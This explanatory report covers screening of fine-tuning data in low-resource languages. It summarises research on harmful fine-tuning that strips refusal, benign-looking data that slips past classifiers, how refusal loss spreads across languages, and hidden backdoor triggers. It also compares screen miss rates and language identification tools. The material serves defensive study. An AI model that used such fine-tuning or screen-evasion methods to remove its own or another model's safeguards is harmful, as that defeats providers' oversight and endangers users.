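# Harm screening of fine-tuning data in low-resource languages

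## What is screened, and where language makes a difference

Harm screening of fine-tuning data means checking training files for harmful content before a company trains a language model on them. Several AI companies let customers adapt a finished model by uploading a file of examples. The company runs the training on its own machines and gives the customer a private version of the model. Companies check the file first because a small number of harmful examples can undo much of the original model's safety training.

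Developers screen fine-tuning data mostly with classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless. Most of these have been built and tested in English and a few other large languages, so they cover low-resource languages poorly. A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled examples, however many people speak it. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) gives Khmer and Swati as examples of low-resource languages. In such languages, a classifier can let harmful text through or block harmless text, and the two errors hurt different people.

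### What a model learns from a file

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task or a language. Each example, called a row, usually contains a user's request and the answer the model should learn to give, sometimes preceded by a standing instruction (the system prompt). In OpenAI's format, each row is one line of a text file, and a file needs at least ten rows. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends starting with 50 well-made rows. A clinic that wants an appointment assistant in Swahili might upload a few hundred rows in which patients ask about opening hours and the answers are in Swahili and in the clinic's tone.

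Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the answers in the file become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as a search for the change Δθ in the original weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, request and answer in row i, and p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The sum covers only the customer's rows, and no term in it rewards the model for keeping what it learned earlier, including refusal.

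Refusal is a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers add it after pretraining on web text, with example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer the model towards preferred answers. A customer's fine-tuning comes later and changes the same weights.

### How few rows it takes

Qi and colleagues measured how easily fine-tuning weakens a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had released openly. They then gave each model 330 different harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The violation rate is the share of these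 test requests that got an answer with the worst grade. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took five updates to the weights, and to 80.3% with fifty.

The test requests did not overlap with the training rows, so the models had picked up something more general than ten bad answers. Qi and colleagues infer that safety training makes fairly shallow changes to a model. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same team, argues that the harmful rows taught the model little new, because it could already answer such requests and the training only removed what had held it back. This explanation fits the results well, but the team inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not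 trace it in the weights.

Fine-tuning on files without harmful content also made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, its violation rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, a similar set, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Ten rows written to push the model towards obedience, without any toxic wording, brought the rate to 87.3%. Such rows are safety-degrading, meaning they weaken refusal when a model trains on them, even if their text is harmless. A classifier that looks for harmful text would therefore miss them.

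The exact figures are out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a newer model may need more rows or fewer. Researchers still treat the weakness as current. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) gives it as the reason for building new defences, and warns that a hostile customer's dataset may look completely benign. The resulting model may also look harmless under evaluation, until it receives a trigger that only the customer knows.

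### The checks, in order

A provider can catch a problem in the uploaded file, during training, in the finished model or in the model's later use. A harm screen here means the whole procedure for checking the uploaded file. It can include identifying the language, running a classifier, applying a threshold to its scores and sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in the version covering GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, describes an automatic scan of training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If the scan finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories were at fault, and the customer is not charged for the job. Customers cannot change the thresholds. According to *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement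 opening that model to fine-tuning, training data passes through the Moderation API, the company's public harm classifier, and a second system that runs on GPT-4.

Customer complaints reveal a little more about how OpenAI's scan works. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer quotes the rejection message, which says the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or tries to create outputs that do. The words "too many" suggest that a file with a few flagged rows can pass. The customer had run the same rows through the public classifier at a very low threshold, and none were flagged. A second customer reports the same in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those files were as clean as their owners believed, but the reports fit the 2023 description of a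 second system. If they are right, customers cannot use the public tool to find out in advance whether a file will pass.

**Training** takes minutes or hours, and a provider can add its own rows to the data at this stage. When Qi and colleagues added 100 rows of harmful requests paired with refusals to their 100 harmful rows, the violation rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. That is much lower, but still far above the original model's 1.8%.

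**The finished model.** OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many test examples in any category. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the trained model, looks for the same four kinds of harm as in the file, and withholds the model if it produces too much harmful content. Neither company names the languages it tests in, which matters because a model may refuse a harmful request in English and comply in another language. Microsoft also keeps no training data from its evaluations, only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects customers but leaves little evidence of how often the checks erred in a given language.

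**The model in use.** In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI says that it continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitors how customers use them. Microsoft's *Azure Open AI content filtering* page describes classifiers that check prompts and answers, and another program that looks for patterns of abuse, such as how often and how severely a customer's traffic sets off the classifiers. If the classifiers miss harmful text in some language, the second program has few detections to count and can miss the abuse too.

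OpenAI's fine-tuning service is now closed to new customers. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's documentation therefore describes a service in its last weeks, but existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Microsoft, by contrast, offered current customers continued training of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and was still adding regions and features to its fine-tuning service in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

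### Counting a screen's mistakes

Suppose a file has 1,000 rows, of which 50 are harmful, and a classifier sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rows | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless rows | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful rows that the classifier passes as harmless, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful rows that it flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless rows that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged rows that are harmful, here 40 of 78, or 51%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one score from 0 to 100, using the formula 2PR / (P + R), and is 62.5 here.

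Precision and F1 change with the share of harmful rows in a file, while the miss rate and the false alarm rate stay the same as long as the rows are of the same kind. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless rows, the same classifier's F1 rises to 87. On a file with 10 harmful rows in 1,000, it catches 8 of them, raises about 40 false alarms and has an F1 of about 28. A high F1 on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance on a customer's file, where harmful rows are usually rare or absent. Anyone who assesses a screen should ask for the miss rate and the false alarm rate for each language.

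Even in English, the miss rate can be very high. Qi and colleagues ran three 2023 moderation tools over their 100 harmful rows. OpenAI's public classifier missed 83 of the requests and 79 of the answers, Perspective missed 96 and 83, and Detoxify missed 94 and 73. The scan inside OpenAI's fine-tuning service stopped none of the rows. GPT-4, a stronger model given a written policy and a grading scale, gave all 100 the worst grade, so the rows were clearly harmful. OpenAI has since replaced its public classifier.

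### Which languages the providers name

Microsoft's *Default safety policies* page lists eight languages in which the company has specifically trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Microsoft says the filters also work in many other languages, but that the quality may vary and customers should do their own testing. Elsewhere, it says the training data covers more than 100 languages, but names the same eight as those the service is designed to support. Customers do not have to specify the language of a text, so they can easily miss that a file is in a language outside the tested eight.

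Microsoft gives this list for its content filters in general, but it also says that its fine-tuning checks rely on that filtering, so the list probably applies to the file scan too. A language's presence on the list doesn't guarantee that the filters work for all its varieties. A user on Microsoft's *content filter* forum page reports that the service failed to detect a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting, and describes adding the term to a blocklist by hand. This is one person's report about one word, but the word falls under self-harm, one of the four categories, and Cantonese speakers would reasonably think of their language as Chinese.

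OpenAI has tested more widely but published less detail. It reports testing its current public classifier, released in September 2024, in 40 languages. The new model scored higher than the old one in 98% of them, with an improvement of 42% overall and 70% in low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds as a score from 0 to 1. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). Telugu and Marathi each have tens of millions of speakers, and Bengali has more than 200 million.

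The score cannot exceed 1, so if Telugu improved 6.4 times on this measure, the old classifier scored at most 0.16 in it. A customer cannot tell from the multiple how good the new classifier is in Telugu, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.32 and a rise from 0.15 to 0.96 would both count as 6.4 times. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a later sheet on the same model, gives scores for each category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It gives no scores by language and repeats only that accuracy improved across forty languages. Someone with a file in Khmer can learn from this that the classifier has improved, but cannot work out how much harmful text it would miss.

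### Who uploads the file

The people who send in files differ in what they want, and a screen sees only their rows.

Some customers intend to adapt powerful models for malicious ends, a group Microsoft mentioned when it introduced its checks. The miss rate is the measure that matters for screening these customers. Because they can choose the language of their file, the provider's effective miss rate against them may be its miss rate in the language it screens worst. Harmful rows in one language may also weaken refusal in others. It is less clear how many harmful rows must pass screening to weaken refusal. The ten rows used by Qi and colleagues made up the whole file, and the same ten could have a weaker effect among thousands of harmless ones.

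Other customers are careless. Some upload old chat logs that contain abuse without reading them. Others train on harmless data and assume that the model will stay as safe as it was. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students whose maker trusts the original safety training and never checks how much of it remains after fine-tuning. A scan can help catch the abuse in the chat logs, but only a test of the finished model can show whether harmless data has made it less safe. Careless customers have no reason to resist such a test.

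The third group is honestly adapting a model to a language it handles badly. In 2023, OpenAI listed answering reliably in a given language among the uses of fine-tuning, with German as the example. A team that wants the same for Swati or Khmer will submit a file almost entirely in a language for which the classifier's error rates are unknown, and false alarms can block the whole job. A conscientious team may also include harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the model learns to decline in the new language too, but a classifier that scores the requests alone will flag those rows. If the provider lowers the flagging threshold for unfamiliar languages because it is unsure how well the classifier works in them, this team will be harmed first.

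None of these checks applies when a user trains an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a private machine, because no provider sees the file. Microsoft states that customers who download models from its catalogue are responsible for how data is processed. Qi and colleagues needed no company's permission for their Llama-2 experiments, and a malicious customer turned away by a good screen can use the same file to train a downloaded model. The screen protects the provider's own models, which may be more capable than the open ones, and the people who use what the provider's customers build.

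## Whether harmful training in one language weakens safety in others

In the main experiment on whether harmful training spreads between languages, fine-tuning on 100 harmful rows in a single language made two models answer harmful requests in all nine languages tested. A provider that checks only the languages its classifier handles well could therefore let through a file in Bengali or Tajik that weakens the model's safety in other languages too. However, the experiment covered few under-resourced languages, and later work gives some reason to doubt that the result holds for those with the least data.

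### When a harmful file matters

A harmful file in an under-resourced language can do damage only if all of the following are true:

- The screen misses it.
- The model learns from it.
- The effect reaches a language in which the model is useful. This may be the language of the file or a larger one, such as English.

Whether the screen misses the file depends on the classifier's miss rate, which tends to be higher in languages with few labelled examples.

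How much the model learns from harmful rows depends partly on how many get through the screen. In English, a small share is enough to remove most refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on about 5,000 rows, 250 of them harmful. The models then refused only 4% and 6% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 95% and 99% after training on harmless rows alone. A screen that removes only the rows it flags and misses half of the harmful ones would leave 250 harmful rows in a file that started with 500. Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement in a low-resource language, where the model may learn less from each row because it understands the text less well.

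It matters in which languages a model stops refusing harmful requests, because its abilities differ between languages. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models described below, answers 66.3% of a set of exam questions correctly in English and 42.9% in Hindi. A malicious customer gains little from a model that has stopped refusing in a language it barely writes. If the same training also stops the model from refusing in English, the customer can get its best answers by asking in that language.

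### The main experiment

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) tested whether harmful fine-tuning in one language weakens safety in others. They used two open models, Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They randomly drew 100 harmful requests with harmful answers from a public English dataset and machine-translated them into Italian, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Russian, Arabic and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the models, each on the 100 pairs in one language, for one pass through the data.

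To measure the violation rate, the team tested each copy on harmful requests from two multilingual test sets, one with 315 requests and the other with about 1,000. They checked the answers with two detectors, the harm classifier Llama Guard 3 and the much larger general model Llama-3.1-405B, and counted an answer as harmful only if both flagged it. This rule reduces false alarms but leaves out any harmful answer that either detector misses.

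The table gives the violation rates of Qwen-2 before and after training on the English pairs.

| Language of the test requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% |

Llama-3.1 changed at least as much. After training on English, its violation rate rose from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic and from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali.

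A screen that skips low-resource languages would miss the opposite case, where a file in one of those languages weakens refusal in English. Poppi and colleagues also tested this, and report high violation rates in every test language, whichever of the nine languages they trained on. Qwen-2 trained on Chinese gave harmful answers more often in English than in Chinese.

The team suggests that the detectors may partly explain that last result, since they may not recognise harm equally well in every language. In the table, Bengali has the lowest rate after training, but if the detectors miss more harmful answers in Bengali, the true figure is higher than 40.0%. The rise from 9.0% is too large for this to cast doubt on the main finding.

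The models also stayed capable, at least in the larger languages. After training on the English pairs, Qwen-2 scored 69.5% on the exam questions in English, slightly above its original 67.3%. But its Bengali score fell from 50.5% to 42.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the team's description of the two models' abilities as comparable.

### Why the effect spreads

Poppi and colleagues propose that the model stores much of its safety training in weights that serve all its languages. Harmful training in any one language would then damage the same weights. To test this, they gave every weight an importance score:

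importance = | (weight after fine-tuning − weight before) × gradient of the loss |

The loss measures how improbable a given harmful answer is under the model, and its gradient at a weight is how quickly the loss changes when that weight moves a little. Multiplying the gradient by how far the weight moved during fine-tuning therefore estimates how much that movement changed the model's tendency to give harmful answers. A weight that moved by 0.002 where the gradient is 5 scores 0.01, while one that moved ten times as far where the gradient is 0.1 scores only 0.002.

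The team could compute the score across two languages, for example by fine-tuning a model on English and then computing the gradient on harmful examples in Bengali. This identifies which of the weights changed by English training matter for harmful answers in Bengali. For each language, the team kept the 20% of weights with the highest scores and counted how many were also in the training language's set.

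The table below shows the overlaps for Qwen-2 in per cent. The last column is a baseline, for which the team computed the gradient on harmless instructions and answers in the training language.

| Trained on | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic | Harmless baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 90.5 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 61.5 | 36.2 |
| Italian | 83.4 | – | 83.3 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 36.1 |
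| Chinese | 69.7 | 84.6 | – | 50.4 | 50.4 | 36.9 |

Two random sets of weights this size would overlap by 20%. The harmless baseline is well above that, so some of these weights probably help produce answers of any kind. But the important weights overlap more between harmful text in two different languages than between harmful and harmless text in the same language. The overlap is smallest for Bengali and Arabic.

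In Llama-3.1, training on English gave an overlap of 98.9% with each of the other four languages examined, against 49.5% for the harmless baseline. Training on French or Hindi gave overlaps of 67% to 71%, with baselines of 52.7% and 50.8%. The team links the higher overlap for English to earlier evidence that Llama models represent concepts in a form closest to English.

Some weights were important in all five languages. In Qwen-2, they made up 41% to 46% of each set of important weights, depending on the training language. Five random sets would share only about 0.2%. The overlap in the harmless baselines was much closer, at 36% to 37%, but they compare only two sets, which makes a high overlap easier to reach.

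Overlap alone does not show that the shared weights cause the harm, so the team copied only these weights from the model fine-tuned on English into the original Qwen-2. The violation rate rose from 0.0% to 31.7% in English, from 0.0% to 20.0% in Chinese and from 9.0% to 29.8% in Bengali, while a control based on harmless data stayed safe. This is good evidence that the shared weights contribute to the harm, but they do not account for all of it, since full fine-tuning had brought the rates to between 40% and 51%.

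The same kind of transplant worked in Turkish, which had not been used to find the shared weights. Poppi and colleagues copied those weights into a version of Llama-3.1 that volunteers had adapted to Turkish. The violation rate rose from 2.9% to 19.4% in Turkish and from 0.9% to 25.7% in English.

### Why freezing the shared weights did not help

Even if a fairly small set of weights holds much of the safety training, a provider may not be able to preserve that training by locking those weights and letting customers train the rest. Earlier researchers tried something similar, but it did not prevent the damage. They suspected that fine-tuning changed the other weights in ways that bypassed the locked ones.

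Poppi and colleagues tested this by freezing the shared weights and repeating the harmful training. They then looked for important weights again and found a second set that did not overlap with the first. The formula guaranteed this lack of overlap, because a frozen weight does not change and so always scores zero. When they copied the second set into the original Qwen-2, the violation rate reached 30.5% in English and 30.8% in Bengali, almost the same as with the first set. In Arabic the rate was 17.5%, compared with 23.8% for the first set.

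Harmful training can therefore produce much the same result by changing different weights, so locking the weights that matter most does not replace checking the data. The team concludes that providers need to filter harmful data in all languages before fine-tuning.

### How far the result reaches

The harmful rows were machine translations from English. Rows written by native speakers would contain slang, local references and indirect wording, and a model might learn something different from them. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests that the difference may be modest. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected literal translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them to fit local culture. Inside the models, the literal and adapted versions differed from harmless requests in almost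 the same way, with a similarity of 0.95 or more on a scale where 1 means identical. This comparison covers only how models represent requests, not what they learn from answers.

The choice of languages is a more serious limit. Arabic, Russian, Chinese, French and Italian all have a great deal of digital text. Of the languages tested, Bengali and Tagalog come closest to being low-resource. For the weight analysis, the team trained Qwen-2 only on English, Italian and Chinese, and Llama-3.1 only on English, French and Hindi.

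The models are also small, and both date from 2024. A later replication by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *TamperBench*, at least covers a wider range of models. They trained 21 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,350 harmful examples machine-translated into French. They then gave each answer to a harmful English request a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The average score was 0.76 after training on French and 0.82 after training on the untranslated examples, so most of the damage carried over from French to English.

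These scores are worst cases, because the team tried 40 combinations of training settings for each model and reported the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability. French is also among the best-resourced languages, so the replication strengthens the general finding but doesn't show that it holds for the languages that screens handle worst.

Larger models are not obviously better protected. In a smaller trial by Hossain and colleagues with 64 harmful examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions. They did not test the two larger models on translated data.

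### Languages in which the model hardly refuses

In the experiment by Poppi and colleagues, both models refused most harmful requests in Bengali before the harmful training. In languages with much less digital text, a model may never have learned to refuse, which would make the effect of a harmful file harder to predict.

Some of the evidence comes from studies of the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Removing this direction while the model runs makes it stop refusing, without any training. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) found that removing a direction taken from one language also stops refusals in others, provided the model has learned to refuse in the source language. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism by a different method. *Who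 Bridges Safety?* (2026) traces safety to a small number of pathways inside the model and reports that strengthening the ones languages share made harmful requests in less-resourced languages succeed less often.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any intervention, the model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These failures include confused or irrelevant replies as well as harmful answers. Even so, the model refused so few requests in Bashkir and Tajik that a harmful fine-tuning file could remove little refusal in those languages.

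Removing the refusal direction derived from Belarusian raised the share of English requests that the model did not refuse to 93%. Removing the Bashkir direction left this share almost unchanged at 6%, and removing the Tajik direction raised it to 33%. Ivanova concludes that a language in which the model hardly refuses yields a direction too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language. The Tajik results fit this conclusion less well than the Bashkir results, because removing the Tajik direction also raised the share of Belarusian requests that the model did not refuse from about 25% to 72%.

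Oppong and colleagues found a similar pattern in four African languages. They measured how much of the English refusal direction appears when a model reads harmful requests in each language. It was less than 10% in most combinations of model and language, with the exception of Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. The same model had slightly negative values for Hausa and Amharic, so how well it connects harmful requests with refusal varies greatly even among African languages.

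Neither study fine-tuned a model on harmful data, so their implications for screening have to be inferred. If the model tends to refuse harmful requests in the language of the file, weakening refusal is an effective way to make the file's answers more probable, and refusal in English may weaken too. Weakening refusal would have less effect on those probabilities if the model already complies in Tajik, for example, so training on harmful Tajik rows might leave refusal in English intact.

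Relying on this would be unwise. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and even harmless training examples can weaken refusal. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which this happened while a model was learning a low-resource language. A newer model with better Tajik may also have learned to refuse in Tajik, which would make it more like the Bengali case.

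### Hidden triggers

Some harmful files plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, rather than causing a general loss of refusal. The model then shows the behaviour it learned from the file only when a request contains a certain cue. Researchers disagree about whether such triggers work in languages other than the one in the file.

In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered training data in one or two languages to plant a behaviour triggered by a cue, then tested models in twelve languages. In several settings, translated cues produced the planted behaviour more than 90% of the time in over half of the languages. Li and colleagues later ran a simplified version with three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They planted a trigger in English or Chinese, used two ways of writing the altered rows, and tested each model in the two languages whose data they had not altered. In all 24 combinations,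 the planted behaviour appeared 0% of the time.

Li and colleagues think their models may have been too weak in several languages for a trigger to transfer between them. The original results fit this explanation. In the BLOOM family of open models, transfer rose with model size and was lowest in five languages absent from BLOOM's pretraining data. In GPT-4o, a far more capable model, transfer averaged 99.5% after training on French and 99.7% after training on Chinese.

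Li and colleagues' simplified test also differed in design, altering one language at a time and teaching the models to insert a brand name. He and colleagues had found this behaviour hard to transfer from a single language, and several of their highest results with BLOOM came from altering two. The trigger barely worked in some of the later tests. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on altered English rows, it succeeded in only 0.7% to 1.0% of English requests, so there was almost no effect to transfer. Weak triggers cannot be the whole explanation, because the Chinese trigger worked far better in Chinese and still did not transfer to the other languages.

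A third experiment casts doubt on the idea that a model's ability in many languages determines whether harmful training in one language weakens safety in others. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) planted a trigger in models that label text as toxic or harmless, using six languages. Their overall success rates include tests in the language of the altered data, so the table separates these from tests in the other five languages. It shows averages calculated from their detailed results for one trigger.

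| Model | Success in the altered language | Success in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya-8B | 74.8% | 1.2% |

Cohere built Aya specifically for use in many languages, but the trigger almost never worked in languages other than that of the altered data, where it worked well. The three models are similar in size, so size does not explain the difference between them. Something in how each model was built or trained must matter, but the experiment does not show what.

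Transfer also depended on the language in which the trigger was planted. In Gemma, a trigger planted in English worked 92.6% of the time in Hindi, but one planted in Hindi worked at most 1.8% of the time in any other language. In Llama-3.1, Hindi triggers worked in other languages between 4.6% and 36.4% of the time. Results for triggers planted in a high-resource language therefore don't reliably predict the effects of a fine-tuning file in a lower-resource one.

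The dispute has limited bearing on the loss of refusal. A trigger is a new association between a cue and a behaviour, and both have to carry over into another language. Refusal already exists in several languages before the harmful training, and damage to the part those languages share is enough to weaken it in all of them. The three models in the simplified test also had no safety training, so the test could not have shown a loss of refusal, and its 0% result does not contradict the findings of Poppi and colleagues.

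### No test on a commercial service

No one appears to have published a test that tracks a harmful file in a low-resource language through a commercial fine-tuning service, from upload and screening to the finished model's answers. Researchers have studied the steps separately, mostly on open models.

The closest test is by He et al., who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on data in French, Chinese and other languages. They found that behaviour planted in one language spread to many others. But because OpenAI had safeguards against hate speech, they mainly trained the models to refuse reasonable requests, and such data contains little that a harm classifier would flag. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's screen would have caught harmful data in any of these languages.

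A provider can run the missing test on its own model by passing a set of known harmful rows in the language through its screen, fine-tuning an internal copy on the rows the screen misses, and comparing violation rates in that language and in English before and after. Without that result, the provider has no good reason to leave a language unchecked. The risk is clearest for languages like Bengali, in which models already refuse most harmful requests and there is direct evidence that the damage spreads to other languages. For Bashkir or Tajik, the argument that safety in English might not weaken rests on one model and on experiments that included no harmful training.

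## Finding out which languages and scripts a file contains

To screen a file properly, a provider needs to know which languages it contains. Customers do not always declare them, and one file may hold several, so a screen needs automatic language identification, which is software that labels a piece of text with its language. The label determines which harm classifier, threshold or reviewer a row gets. It is nearly always right for large languages in their usual script but often wrong for low-resource languages, and a wrong label can send a harmful row to a classifier that does not work for its language.

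### How the tools work

Many current tools build on fastText, a simple and fast text classifier. It cuts a text into words and short character sequences. In GlotLID, the open tool with the widest coverage, the sequences are two to five characters long, so the Swahili word "habari" yields "ha", "hab", "bari" and so on. For each word and sequence, the tool has learned a list of numbers from labelled text. It averages these lists over the whole text, computes a raw score z for every language it knows, and turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

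score of language k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The tool gives each language it was trained on a share, and the language with the highest share becomes the label. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) adds a threshold and labels the text "undetermined" if no language reaches it. Without a threshold, a text in a language the tool wasn't trained on still gets the label of one it was trained on. The shares must add up to 1, so in a mixed text, a higher share for one language leaves less for the others.

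A newer method, UniLID, learns separately for each language how often different word pieces occur, then picks the language under which the text is most probable. Developers can therefore add a language without retraining the rest. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test with 235 languages, UniLID reached 69% accuracy from five sample texts per language, compared with 10.5% for fastText, and 89% from 25. UniLID's advantage is less clear with full training data, and it scored slightly below GlotLID on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

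### Coverage and accuracy

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of language identification tools. It tested eight tools on web text in 109 languages that volunteers, mostly native speakers, had labelled line by line. The table gives the average F1 for six of the tools, each over the languages it covers. The clean text consists of professional translations.

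| Tool | Languages covered | F1 on clean text | F1 on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 1,868 | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| FUN-LangID | 1,634 | 86.2 | 57.8 |
| AfroLID (African languages) | 517 | 67.9 | 43.5 |
| NLLB fastText | 218 | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 193 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 158 | 87.8 | 79.3 |

CLD2 looks best on web text partly because its average leaves out many of the harder languages. On 76 languages that seven of the tools share, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7 with all test sets combined. OpenLID-v3, which has since succeeded OpenLID, covers 194 languages and adds a label for text that is not language, such as code. According to *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026), the commercial tools of large firms such as Google and Meta concentrate on a few hundred languages with many speakers.

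Language identification is less accurate for languages with less digital text. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) groups languages into six resource classes. On one set of translated sentences, GlotLID's F1 was 85.9 in the third-lowest class, 68.3 in the second-lowest and 55.3 in the lowest. Part of the drop comes from languages that GlotLID does not cover.

Even these figures may overstate how well the tools work. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing tools to find text for the volunteers to label, so the volunteers rarely saw text that every tool misses. For many of its smallest languages, GlotLID was trained mostly on Bible translations, and often no other text exists to test it on, though a customer's chat logs are very different from the Bible.

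General-purpose language models did worse in the same study and cost far more to run. On African languages, GPT-5 had an F1 of 66.6, against 90.6 for GlotLID, though newer models may have narrowed that gap. GlotLID processed about 3,100 sentences a second on a laptop chip, so 100,000 short rows would take about half a minute.

### Where identification goes wrong

Closely related languages share much of their vocabulary, and some sentences are valid in more than one of them. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects such sentences. OpenLID labelled 91% of those valid in both Czech and Slovak as Czech, and GlotLID labelled 97% of the Portuguese–Galician ones as Portuguese. The bias usually favours the larger language, though fastText's own model labelled more of the Czech–Slovak sentences as Slovak. Mistaking a language for a close relative is often the mildest error for a harm screen,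 since a classifier that works well on Portuguese can probably handle much of the text in a Galician row.

Short rows contain little evidence of their language, especially if they consist of names, dates or menu items. In the web test, GlotLID labelled a line listing football clubs as Banjar, a language of Indonesia, and a French line about an investment adviser as Dutch. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than ten characters because it made little sense to identify their language. Fine-tuning files contain many short rows, such as "yes", "thanks" or a product code.

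Languages are harder to identify in romanised text because the strongest clue, the script, is missing. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts, but in Latin letters they share many words and even many spellings. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results for the official languages of India of nearly 99% accuracy in native script and just over 80% in romanised text. The earlier developers had trained on text romanised by a program that always spelled a given word the same way, whereas people's spellings vary. When Benton and colleagues trained a simple fastText model on varied spellings, F1 rose from the earlier best of 74.7 to 85.4, and adding romanised text from the web raised it to 88.2.

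In the same comparison, the earlier system was 96.0% accurate on test text that a program had romanised, but 80.4% accurate on text that people had romanised. A provider that romanises its test rows automatically will therefore overestimate its tool's accuracy.

Language identification can be far worse for romanized text from outside South Asia. Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian sentences into Latin letters. FastText, OpenLID and GlotLID were almost perfect on the original sentences but did not identify the language of a single converted one.

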